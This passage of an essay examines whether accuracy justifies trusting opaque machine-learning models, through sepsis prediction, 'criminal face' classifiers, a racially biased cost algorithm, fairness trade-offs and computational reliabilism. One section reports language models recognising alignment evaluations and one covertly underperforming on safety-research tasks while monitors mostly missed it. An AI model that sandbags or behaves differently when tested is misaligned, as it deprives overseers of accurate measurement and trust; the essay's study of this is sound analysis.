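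Different patients may explain only part of this gap. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes, a definition he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The two AUCs therefore measure success at different tasks, and both halves of step 2 were in doubt.

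The choice of inputs may have been another cause. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) mention in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a warning that depends on the order may come too late to be useful. The first version was a form of logistic regression, which shows that even a model far simpler than a deep network can fail in a new hospital. Simplicity does make some failures easier to anticipate, because a doctor who sees antibiotics among the inputs can object before anyone runs a test.

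Later studies of the first version found that its performance varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs in external tests from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more cases of sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Hospitals with many cases of sepsis, where the model tended to be weakest, have the most use for a warning.

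Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past records. Wong and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. The first version, which ran silently on the same patients, ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse than the second at every site.

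The second version kept its accuracy in hospitals outside Epic's own tests. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because adjusting a model to a hospital's own patients removes some of the difference that an external test is supposed to measure. The figures also leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

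Even with the adjustment, hospitals needed different thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to flag every patient with a score of at least 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could use a threshold of 37. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model locally and plan for false alarms. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

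Researchers from Northwell Health, a hospital system in New York, pooled external tests of several of Epic's models in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). According to TechTarget, the review covered 22 studies and 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, and no model had an average AUC above 0.79. To show how accuracy changes in new hospitals, the table compares the results for two of these models with Epic's own figures. It also includes the second sepsis model from the study by Wong and colleagues.

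| Model | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in external tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 (pooled) |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 (pooled) |
| Sepsis, second version | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 (four health systems) |

The first sepsis model lost about half of its reported advantage over guessing. The readmission model lost about an eighth, and the second sepsis model lost little or nothing. These three models, all from one company, are too few to establish how much a model typically loses.

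Performance also differs widely between hospitals, which the averages obscure. In the pooled results for the first sepsis model, the review attributed 99.7% of the variation between studies to real differences rather than chance. Reviews of other models find similar variation. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (2026) covered 235 models that predict which sepsis patients will die, few of which had undergone rigorous external validation. The externally validated models it pooled had an average AUC of 0.794, with 96% of the variation due to real differences. Its researchers warn against treating that average as a precise or general measure of performance. A hospital therefore can't estimate a model's AUC on its own patients by subtracting a standard amount from the developer's figure.

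### Systems that can tell a test from ordinary use

A retinal classifier's output depends only on the photograph, so the same photograph gets the same grade in a test as in a clinic. A language model's input often also contains clues about who is asking and why. These clues can affect its output, so it may answer the same question differently in a test than in use.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations test whether a system behaves as its developers intend.

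This figure undermines the usual reason for thinking that the model behaved no differently as a result, although it does not show that the model did behave differently. Inferring performance in use from a test score assumes that the test cases are random draws from the cases of use. If a system can tell the two apart, they are different populations, and the score estimates performance only on the test cases. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the modifier is whether the system is being tested, and a tester can't set it to "no" in a test that the system recognises.

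The stated purpose of a task can also change the result, as OpenAI found in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). On matched coding tasks, its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was framed as capabilities research (making AI more capable) and about 10% when it was framed as safety research. The model did not disclose the drop, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI associated the drop with GPT-6 Astra's ethical doubts but did not find the exact cause.

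At those rates, a tester who used only the capabilities framing would have overestimated the model's results on safety research by about 60%. The two kinds of task were matched, so a reviewer who compared only their technical content would have judged them alike. Whether a difference between test and use matters depends on what the system responds to, and nobody has a complete list of what an opaque system responds to.

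### What better validation would catch

A defender of opaque models can reply that these are all failures of validation, which better validation could fix without anyone needing to understand how the models work. This reply has considerable merit, because researchers discovered the drop in the COVID-19 networks' performance, the spread among the 50 image classifiers and the weakness of the sepsis model by running tests. DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps to help decide which parts of the X-rays to examine, but they confirmed the effect of the side markers by editing images and recording the outputs. However, a list of known failures leaves out any that nobody has found.

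Better sampling helps most when the problem is a new population. If a hospital tests a sepsis model on a large random sample of its own patients, with a definition of sepsis that its doctors accept, the score applies to that hospital, however opaque the model is. The hospital has to repeat the test from time to time, because its patients and equipment will change.

Better sampling exposes some shortcuts but not others. Taking positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals, and processing them in the same way, would have removed most of the benefit of recognising a hospital's side markers. It would not have exposed a classifier that used a patient's sex, if sex and COVID-19 were related in every hospital in the sample. That classifier's test score would be accurate for those hospitals, and its performance would fall only if the relationship changed.

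Underspecification poses a similar problem. Photographs from a clinic's own cameras would show which of ten retinal classifiers with equal test accuracy works best there, but not which will work best on a camera the clinic has yet to buy. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend testing explicitly for each behaviour that a use requires, but such tests cover only the behaviours someone has thought of.

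A system that can recognise a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Better sampling would not fix this, because even if every test case were an exact copy of a real one, other signs of the test could still affect the system's behaviour. Comparing matched tasks can reveal the effect of a particular framing, but only if someone thinks to try it, and both versions are still tests. Evaluators can try to make their tests harder to recognise, or they can measure performance in ordinary use, which requires checking the system's answers after people have started relying on them.

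## Value judgements in labels, data and error thresholds

A hospital that checks a model in ordinary use still compares its outputs with recorded answers, and somebody had to decide what to record. Ophthalmologists who grade a retinal photograph are at least looking for the disease the clinic wants to find. Many other models predict the actions of courts, police forces or insurers, such as convictions, arrests or payments. An accurate model of this kind matches the record of those actions, which may not be what its user wants to know. Step 2 of the argument from accuracy to trust requires that the recorded answers measure what matters, and people's choices and values help determine whether they do.

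### A classifier of "criminal" faces

In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) answer critics of their study, which tested whether a computer can tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They had collected 1,856 ID photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55. Of these, 730 showed "criminals". Police notices about wanted suspects supplied 330 of them, and a city police department supplied the rest. The other 1,126, of "non-criminals", came from the web. Wu and Zhang cropped each picture to the face, converted it to greyscale and evened out the brightness.

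They trained four kinds of classifier and tested them by cross-validation, which means testing a model on each part of the data after training it on the other parts. The best classifier, a neural network, labelled 89.51% of the photographs correctly. Labelling every man a non-criminal would have been correct about 61% of the time. The network's AUC, which measures how well it ranked criminals above non-criminals, was 0.954.

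As a control, Wu and Zhang repeated the experiment with randomly assigned labels, and average accuracy fell to 48%. They concluded that overfitting could not explain the original result, and that only an "intrinsic separability" of the two sets of faces could. The control supports the first conclusion but not the second, because randomizing the labels breaks their link to the source of each photograph as well as to the face. A classifier that had only learned to tell police photographs from web photographs would also have dropped to chance.

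*Criminal machine learning*, a case study from the university course Calling Bullshit, suggests that the photographs from the two sources may have differed in facial expression. Companies and professionals choose their website pictures to make a good impression, while nobody chooses a police ID photograph for that reason. In the examples Wu and Zhang published, the non-criminals seem to smile faintly and the criminals to frown. Two of the features that best separated the groups fit this explanation. The "criminal" faces had a more curved upper lip and a smaller angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, and smiling straightens the lip and widens the mouth.

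Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for smiling, though not for fainter expressions, and that their Chinese colleagues saw the web faces as more relaxed rather than smiling. But how relaxed someone looks also depends on the occasion. Wu and Zhang had added visible noise to the images to try to rule out traces of particular cameras. This lowered the network's accuracy to 76.88%, but such noise would not hide an expression. Calling Bullshit had access to only six of the photographs and some composite faces, so it could not prove that expression was the cue, but the study's design can't rule that out.

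Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, showed how easily such a result can arise. They trained a simple classifier to separate police mugshots from faces in a standard research collection, and it classified 95.86% of held-out images correctly. It then labelled 63% of 689 faces from a third collection as criminal, although they expected almost nobody there to have a conviction. The mugshots and the other training faces came from different sources, the same flaw that DeGrave and colleagues found in the positive and negative COVID-19 X-rays. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a more convincing test using photographs of identical twins, only one of whom has a criminal record.

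Better photographs would fix the problem with the sources but not the problem with the label. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five pictures of one person: before they think of committing a crime, while they plan it, after they commit it, in prison, and after release. A developer has to label each picture, and any labelling rule implies something implausible, such as that a conviction changes a person's face. The label also depends on place and time. US states made marital rape a crime at different times between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, so the same act could make a man a criminal in one state but not in another.

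Criminality in this sense is a legal and social status. A classifier trained on perfectly matched photographs of convicted and unconvicted men might work by detecting whatever makes a court more likely to convict. Calling Bullshit cites evidence that juries convict unattractive defendants more often. Wu and Zhang conceded that treating convictions as "ground truth" had been "a serious oversight on our part". They also could not control for the men's social and economic status, and expected their classifiers to do worse with that control.

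### A health score that was accurate about cost

The face study had faulty data as well as a faulty label, but a model can also cause problems when it predicts its target well. This happened with a commercial algorithm for choosing patients. US health systems use risk scores to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The records included the algorithm's inputs, its outputs and the patients' later health.

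The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year from insurance claims, without using race as an input. Its predictions were about equally good for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But the hospital used the score to find the patients with the greatest need. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8.

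Cost understated Black patients' health needs because they generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible causes, including poorer access to transport, less trust in doctors, and discrimination. A model that predicts cost correctly will therefore give Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

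They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Model's target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
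| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but also had some ability to predict the others. Someone comparing the models only on how well they predicted cost would have picked the first, which selected about half as many Black patients as the third.

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the maker and the researchers replaced the target with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost, but kept the same inputs and training process, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

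According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, New York's regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum developed the algorithm, to stop using it or provide evidence against the study. UnitedHealth responded that the study had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost". It added that the score was only one of many pieces of information, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. The first point is true but does not answer the criticism, and the study gives some evidence against the second. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores, so doctors had corrected little of the bias.

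Researchers now call this problem label bias and have found it in other medical models. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) describes how early heart-risk calculators predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. The American Heart Association has since released equations that cover both.

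Finding the fault in the cost model required knowing what the model predicted and how that quantity related to health. A hospital can ask for this information even when the model itself is opaque. In this case nobody had to interpret a network's weights, and an analyst quoted by Fierce Healthcare even described Optum's algorithm as a rules-based system rather than AI.

### Correct predictions that users misread

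Policing can produce a similar gap between what a model predicts and what its users think it predicts. Suppose that 10% of the people in each of two districts commit an offence in a given year. The police catch three in ten offenders in the first district, where they patrol heavily, and one in ten in the second. The arrest rates are then 3% and 1%. A model trained on arrests will correctly give residents of the first district three times the risk of arrest, and its predictions will match new arrest records. A judge who takes the score as the risk of offending will be wrong about both districts. If the police use the score to move more patrols to the first district, the difference in arrest rates will grow, and the model will seem even better supported.

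Obermeyer and colleagues list other targets with the same weakness. Credit scores predict outcomes related to income, so they pick up inequalities in employment and pay. Hiring models predict supervisors' ratings, which may reflect the supervisors' prejudices. Leaving race or sex out of the inputs doesn't solve this, because an address, a job history or a pattern of insurance claims can carry much of the same information.

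Access to care can also affect which patients appear in the data. Coots and colleagues discuss a score for the risk that a patient with heart failure will die in hospital. Black patients in the data behind the score died less often than others, which surprised researchers. One possible explanation is that patients who had already seen a cardiologist at the hospital were more likely to be admitted to its cardiology service, and fewer Black patients had seen one. The Black patients who were admitted may therefore have had better access to care and been healthier than other Black patients with the disease. If so, the lower death rate was real in those hospitals but does not show how dangerous heart failure is for Black patients in general. Coots and colleagues warn that the score might underestimate Black patients' risk in a hospital that serves many patients with poor access to care.

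In each of these cases, the model would score well on a held-out test, because the same social process generated both the training and test records. A user needs to know how those records came about and cannot learn this from the test.

### Inductive risk

Even with a suitable target, someone has to decide when the evidence for a model is good enough. That decision carries what philosophers call inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, with the harm that follows from each error. In 1953, Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements in making it. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has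 no defects.

Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to earlier stages of research, including how scientists describe their data. In one of her examples, pathologists disagreed about which liver slides from rats given dioxin, a toxic pollutant, showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes a study less likely to miss a real danger but more likely to raise a false alarm. A doctor who labels a borderline retinal photograph for a training set faces the same trade-off, and a model trained on many such labels will tend to classify borderline photographs as the doctors did.

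*Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan 2022) applies this reasoning to the decision to accept a finished model as a source of understanding. Sullivan compares two neural networks of similar opacity. One distinguishes melanomas from healthy moles. Wang and Kosinski built the other to classify people as gay or heterosexual from photographs of their faces, and offered it as support for a theory about the origins of sexual orientation. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous. But the supposed link between facial structure and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial, and people have used similar claims about faces to justify racism and eugenics.

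Sullivan concludes that higher stakes require both more external validation and more transparency. External validation here means any independent evidence that connects a model to the phenomenon, including but not limited to tests in new places. Sullivan calls a lack of this evidence "link uncertainty". Transparency is needed because researchers must check that the model uses the pattern they attribute to it. Researchers examined the sexual orientation model with saliency maps and found that it relied heavily on superficial features such as makeup and hairstyle. The theory was about the shape of the face, so the model's accuracy supported the theory much less than it had seemed to.

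The second conclusion does not show that a clinic must see inside a model before using it. Sullivan asks whether a model can explain a phenomenon and explicitly sets deployment aside. Transparency is also most useful when nobody has thought of the right outside test, and researchers could have looked for the effect of grooming by testing the classifier on people photographed without makeup and with their hair covered.

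When the stakes are higher, a claim about a model's error rate needs more evidence before it is accepted. The strength of a given piece of evidence stays the same, so a test on 1,000 cases supports the claim equally well whether the model classifies skin moles or holiday photographs.

### Where to set the threshold

When a model outputs a probability, its user can state the balance of harms exactly. Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each compared with making the right decision. Treating the patient as diseased has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because it is a mistake only if the patient is healthy. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. Acting is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

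p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. If the two are equally harmful, it is 50%. A developer who picks the threshold with the highest accuracy is also making a value judgement, because counting all errors equally means treating them as equally harmful.

Thresholds in medicine are often far below 50%. Coots and colleagues report a recommended threshold of 2% for lung cancer screening and 1.5% for diabetes screening. Under the formula, these thresholds imply that missing a case of lung cancer is about 49 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, and that missing a case of diabetes is about 66 times as bad as an unnecessary blood test. The same formula implies that a 50.7% chance of severe retinopathy is enough for a doctor in Tamil Nadu to act, as long as a miss is at least as bad as an unneeded examination.

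Wu and Zhang used a related calculation to defend themselves against the charge that their classifier was dangerous. They assumed that it flags 89% of criminals and 7% of other men, and that 0.36% of men are criminals. A flagged man then has only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. They took this as a reason not to use the classifier, but that conclusion also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Someone who thought that missing a criminal was 30 times as bad as accusing an innocent man would act on any probability above about 3.2%, and so would act on the flag. Most people would reject that value judgement, especially since a man labelled a criminal may find that others stop believing what he says.

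A more accurate model may also bring little benefit if few decisions change. Coots and colleagues compared two simple models of diabetes risk, only one of which used race and ethnicity. The other clearly underestimated the risk for Asian patients and overestimated it for White patients. Yet the two models made the same screening recommendation for 94% of people, and most of the rest were close to the threshold, where screening does about as much good as harm. By a simplified measure of net benefit, the more accurate model was only 0.2% better. That measure left out any harm from using race in medicine, such as stigma, so it was not enough to decide which model a clinic should prefer.

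### Why one accuracy figure cannot settle fairness

Errors can also fall unevenly on different groups, and the common measures of this unevenness conflict with each other. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica accused it of racial discrimination because its error rates differed between Black and White defendants. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race, which could be true even though the error rates differed.

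The conflict is easy to see with three quantities. Precision (v) is the share of flagged people who really are positive. The miss rate (m) is the share of positive people whom the model fails to flag. The base rate (b) is the share of the group who are positive. Together, they fix the false-positive rate, which is the share of negative people whom the model wrongly flags:

false-positive rate = b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − v) ÷ v × (1 − m).

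Suppose a model has a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and the base rate is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 350 | 140 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |
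| Accuracy | 70% | 88% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the model misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. If the developers equalised the false-positive rates, precision or the miss rate would have to differ between the groups. Loftus and colleagues explain that Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova proved that no score can be both calibrated and equal in its error rates, except in special cases such as perfect prediction or equal base rates. The overall accuracy of 79% does not show which of these properties a court has given up.

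The conflict follows from arithmetic, so better access to the model's workings would not remove it. People have to decide which kind of equality matters most for a given use. Coots and colleagues argue that in medical screening the answer is often none. At the 2% risk threshold for lung cancer screening, one risk model misses 44% of Hispanic people who have the disease but 10% of Black people who do. To bring the miss rate to about 15% in every group, clinics would have to lower the threshold to 1.1% for Hispanic people and raise it to 2.3% for Black people. Some Hispanic people would then get scans likely to do them more harm than good, and some Black people would lose scans likely to help them.

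This argument is strong when the risk estimates are accurate for every group and there are enough scans for everyone. It is weaker for predicting reoffending, where a false alarm mainly harms the person flagged and a correct one mainly benefits others. The base rates for reoffending may also be inaccurate. If group A's recorded rate is higher partly because the police watch its members more closely, even a perfectly calibrated score will reproduce that difference.

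### Whether accuracy itself stays factual

A defender of accuracy can accept much of this and reply that values should guide people when they choose a target and a threshold. Once they have chosen, on this view, whether the model's outputs match the target is a matter of fact. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in a similar way in 1956, arguing that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide what to do.

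Coots and colleagues apply this division of labour to kidney disease. Older equations for estimating kidney function adjusted for race, giving Black patients higher estimates than other patients with the same test results. Critics objected that this pushed Black patients down the list for transplants, and many hospitals began to leave out the adjustment. But the unadjusted estimates tended to understate Black patients' kidney function, which could lead to overtreatment. Coots and colleagues would keep the estimate as accurate as possible and have policymakers who want transplants distributed more equally write that goal into the rules for allocating kidneys. Researchers later replaced race in one of the equations with a blood marker, which made it approximately accurate for both groups.

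The reply also holds for the cost model. Its accuracy in predicting cost was a fact, and the fault lay in using cost to stand for need. But the hospital could not have determined from facts about accuracy which measure of need to use instead. Avoidable cost and active chronic conditions are both reasonable choices, and they produced groups that were 21.0% and 26.7% Black, respectively.

The reply is harder to defend when the recorded answers may not measure even the chosen target. Coots and colleagues give the example of a model meant to predict diabetes. If researchers learn who has diabetes only by asking whether a doctor has ever diagnosed it, the model will underestimate the risk for people who rarely see doctors. This is a factual error, so the reply still holds, but researchers need blood tests to detect it because checking the model against the same survey answers won't reveal it.

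Sullivan's example of racial bias in police stops is harder. The police records gave each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The researchers thought this could introduce errors, and suggested asking the drivers or having someone else judge from their licence photographs. Which of these gives the correct answer depends partly on what race is, and Sullivan argues that social and political values enter into that question. Each method defines a different target. A model's accuracy for each target is still a fact, but the claim that "the model is accurate" is incomplete until someone specifies how the answers were recorded.

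The reply does very little to defend the face classifier. There is no fact about whether a face is criminal, so the output cannot match one. Whether a court has convicted a man is a matter of fact, but Wu and Zhang's test did not measure how well the network predicts this, because the photographs for each label came from a different source.

Rudner anticipated the answer Jeffrey later gave. He pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% is also accepting a claim on incomplete evidence. With a machine learning model, someone has to decide that the test set was large enough, the labels good enough and the calibration close enough to report that figure. How much checking is enough depends on what will happen to people if the figure is wrong. The stakes therefore affect when a hospital may rely on a reported accuracy, but not how many patients the model classifies correctly.

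## The reliabilist case for believing opaque models

Suppose a hospital has chosen a sensible target, checked its labels and tested a classifier on its own patients. It still has to decide whether this justifies believing an output that nobody can explain. According to step 4 of the argument from accuracy to trust, it does. The most developed defence of that step is computational reliabilism. On this view, a model's output is justified if the model belongs to a reliable system, and people can show that the system is reliable using evidence from outside the model's inner workings. The philosopher Juan Durán developed the view first for computer simulations and later for machine learning.

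### From simulations to medicine

Scientists who write every equation in a simulation still can't check every step the computer performs. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) compares these scientists to mathematicians, who can't test a claim about all whole numbers one number at a time but can prove it by a general method such as induction. Similarly, scientists might be entitled to believe a result they can't retrace if they have good methods for establishing that the simulation is reliable.

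Durán and Formanek adapt Goldman's process reliabilism by treating the simulation as the process that has to be reliable. A person's belief about the results is justified if the belief comes from a reliable simulation. They borrow Goldman's example of a good cup of espresso, which makes another good cup tomorrow likely if it came from a reliable machine but was just luck if it came from a bad one.

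They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which looks for results that different models share. The third is the history of which techniques have worked or failed before, and the fourth is expert judgement. They illustrate robustness analysis with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the country into cells on a map. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second put the share of people infected 5–10% higher because it assumed that people mix evenly. The comparison therefore supports the predicted timing more than the predicted size.

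Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak evidence on its own because it can be idiosyncratic, and they consider verification and validation stronger evidence. In climate science, however, the data needed for validation are scarce, so more depends on experts. Durán and Formanek offer no way to measure how much reliability each source provides.

Verification is one of the stronger sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable, but it provides much less support in machine learning. Verifying a simulation means comparing the program with equations that scientists wrote down beforehand. Engineers can verify the code that trains a classifier, but nobody has written down the rule the classifier is supposed to learn, so they have nothing to compare the learned rule with. The case for the classifier's reliability therefore depends more on validation and expert judgement.

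Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the view to medicine. They imagine an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that medical staff are justified in believing a dose is right if the system is reliable, even though the staff can't follow the calculation. Of the four sources, Durán and Jongsma are most interested in expert knowledge, because medical decisions depend so heavily on it.

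### Two definitions of justification

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the theory to algorithms in general and contrasts two definitions of justification. On the transparency view, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if (a) someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and (b) the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm did reach it that way. On the reliabilist view, the person is justified if and only if the output came from a reliable algorithmic system, meaning one whose outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. To achieve this, people must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained the system in accordance with a range of reliability indicators, which are methods, measures, practices and forms of expertise that count as evidence of reliability.

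For a retinal photograph, the first definition requires an explanation of how the network got from its pixels to its grade, while the second requires evidence about how the system handles photographs of this kind.

Durán treats reliability as a propensity, or tendency, rather than a track record, so "most of the time" covers future cases as well as past ones. A perfect record with one type of camera therefore does not make a classifier reliable for a clinic with several, and a classifier can be reliable before anyone has used it. The track record is evidence of the propensity, and the quality of that evidence depends on how well the past cases cover the range.

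Durán gives two further reasons why high accuracy is not enough. Developers can manufacture a high score by selecting the data and tuning the settings. An accurate model can also misrepresent its subject. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, predicted the positions of the planets well but placed the Earth at the centre. This example supports a narrower conclusion than Durán draws. The accuracy of Ptolemy's astronomy gave astronomers good reason to believe its prediction of where Mars would appear next month, but did not justify believing its theory of how the planets move.

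### Three types of reliability indicator

Durán sorts the indicators into three types. The first, technical performance, covers accuracy, error rates, data handling, testing and code quality. These indicators can also count against a system, as with Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses because of software errors. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from harming a patient.

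The second type, computer-based scientific practice, concerns how well a system incorporates established knowledge and expertise. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to search for existing drugs that might help patients, and it identified baricitinib, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. The system drew on research papers and drug data, stored in a graph that links diseases, genes and drugs. Durán imagines a second version that suggests a drug by finding patterns in data, with no accepted biology built in. He thinks researchers would be justified in believing its suggestion only after clinical trials and comparison with what they already know about the disease.

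Expertise built into a system can also limit where the system is reliable. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommends cancer treatments, had some success in the US. Durán reports that in South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the judgement of local doctors. This shows that approval in one country didn't predict approval in another, although the disagreement doesn't prove that the system was wrong.

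Durán calls the third type the social construction of reliability. Most of his examples are forms of scrutiny, such as replication and scientific debate, though the name could suggest that a community makes a model reliable by agreeing that it is. After the baricitinib result, other researchers warned that the drug might suppress part of the body's defence against viruses and harm patients with weak immune systems, and the team accepted that limit.

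A model that predicted pneumonia risk shows what such scrutiny can add. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which matched the data. But the patients in the data had received different levels of care depending on their condition. Doctors tend to assume that a risk score describes what would happen if everyone received the same care, so a doctor could have sent an asthmatic patient home because of a statistically correct prediction.

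In the baricitinib case, researchers examined the output itself, and their confidence in the drug came largely from that examination and only partly from the reliability of the system that suggested it. This works for drug discovery, where a system produces a few suggestions and researchers can spend months on each. When a screening programme grades hundreds of thousands of photographs, people can't debate every one, so the social indicators have to concern the system as a whole.

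### The indicators applied to retinal screening

The tests in the US and France, and the tests of a later system in India, are strong evidence of the retinal classifier's technical performance. The main evidence against it is that similar classifiers performed unevenly with a new type of camera.

Scientific practice gives the network mixed support. The network contains no rules about lesions, so it is built more like Durán's imaginary drug finder than like BenevolentAI. Its task does connect it to medical knowledge, because ophthalmologists already diagnose retinopathy from these photographs and they supplied the labels, whereas Wu and Zhang had no established science linking faces to crime. But nobody has confirmed that the network relies on the same signs as the doctors.

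The social evidence includes published results that outsiders can dispute and a field study in Thailand that found that poor lighting was a problem. The Indian clinics have also adapted to a known limit of their system by referring patients with ungradable photographs to a doctor.

Together, these indicators give good reason to think the Indian system is reliable in clinics like those where researchers tested it. But if being right about most patients makes the system reliable, then Durán's definition implies that all its outputs are justified, including its reports of severe disease, only about half of which were correct. To avoid this problem, a reliabilist has to assess reliability separately for each kind of output, and the evidence may be much better for some kinds than for others.

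### Alvarado's three challenges

In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024), the philosopher Ramón Alvarado raises three problems for the theory. One is the transmission of warrant, or whether the support an indicator provides passes to the model's output. A skilled team following good practice can still build a bad classifier, so it isn't obvious why the team's skill should justify believing the classifier's output about a patient.

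Durán leaves open whether indicators make a system reliable or only let us credit it with reliability. The second reading is enough to answer the challenge. An indicator is useful evidence if it is more common among reliable systems than among unreliable ones. Suppose that half of the classifiers a hospital could buy are reliable, and that 90% of the reliable ones and 10% of the unreliable ones pass a test. A classifier that passes then has a 90% chance of being reliable. Suppose also that expert teams built 90% of the reliable classifiers and 80% of the unreliable ones. Knowing only that experts built a classifier raises the chance that it is reliable from 50% to about 53%.

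This reply requires knowing roughly how common each indicator is among good and bad systems. Statistical theory provides this information for a test on held-out data when its conditions hold. Nobody has comparable figures for expert approval or scientific debate, so the social and scientific indicators may provide much less support than they seem to.

Alvarado also asks whether an account of an artefact's reliability can leave out its internal features. A reliabilist can agree that a network's weights determine how reliable it is and still deny that a doctor must understand them, just as a person can learn that a car is reliable without knowing how its engine works. But several of Durán's indicators require someone to examine a system's internal features. The investigation of Therac-25 examined its software, and Durán credits BenevolentAI for the biology in its graph. Durán also uses this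 graph to illustrate the transparency view. On that view, the graph justifies the output by showing how the system reached baricitinib, whereas a reliabilist takes it as a reason to expect good suggestions in general.

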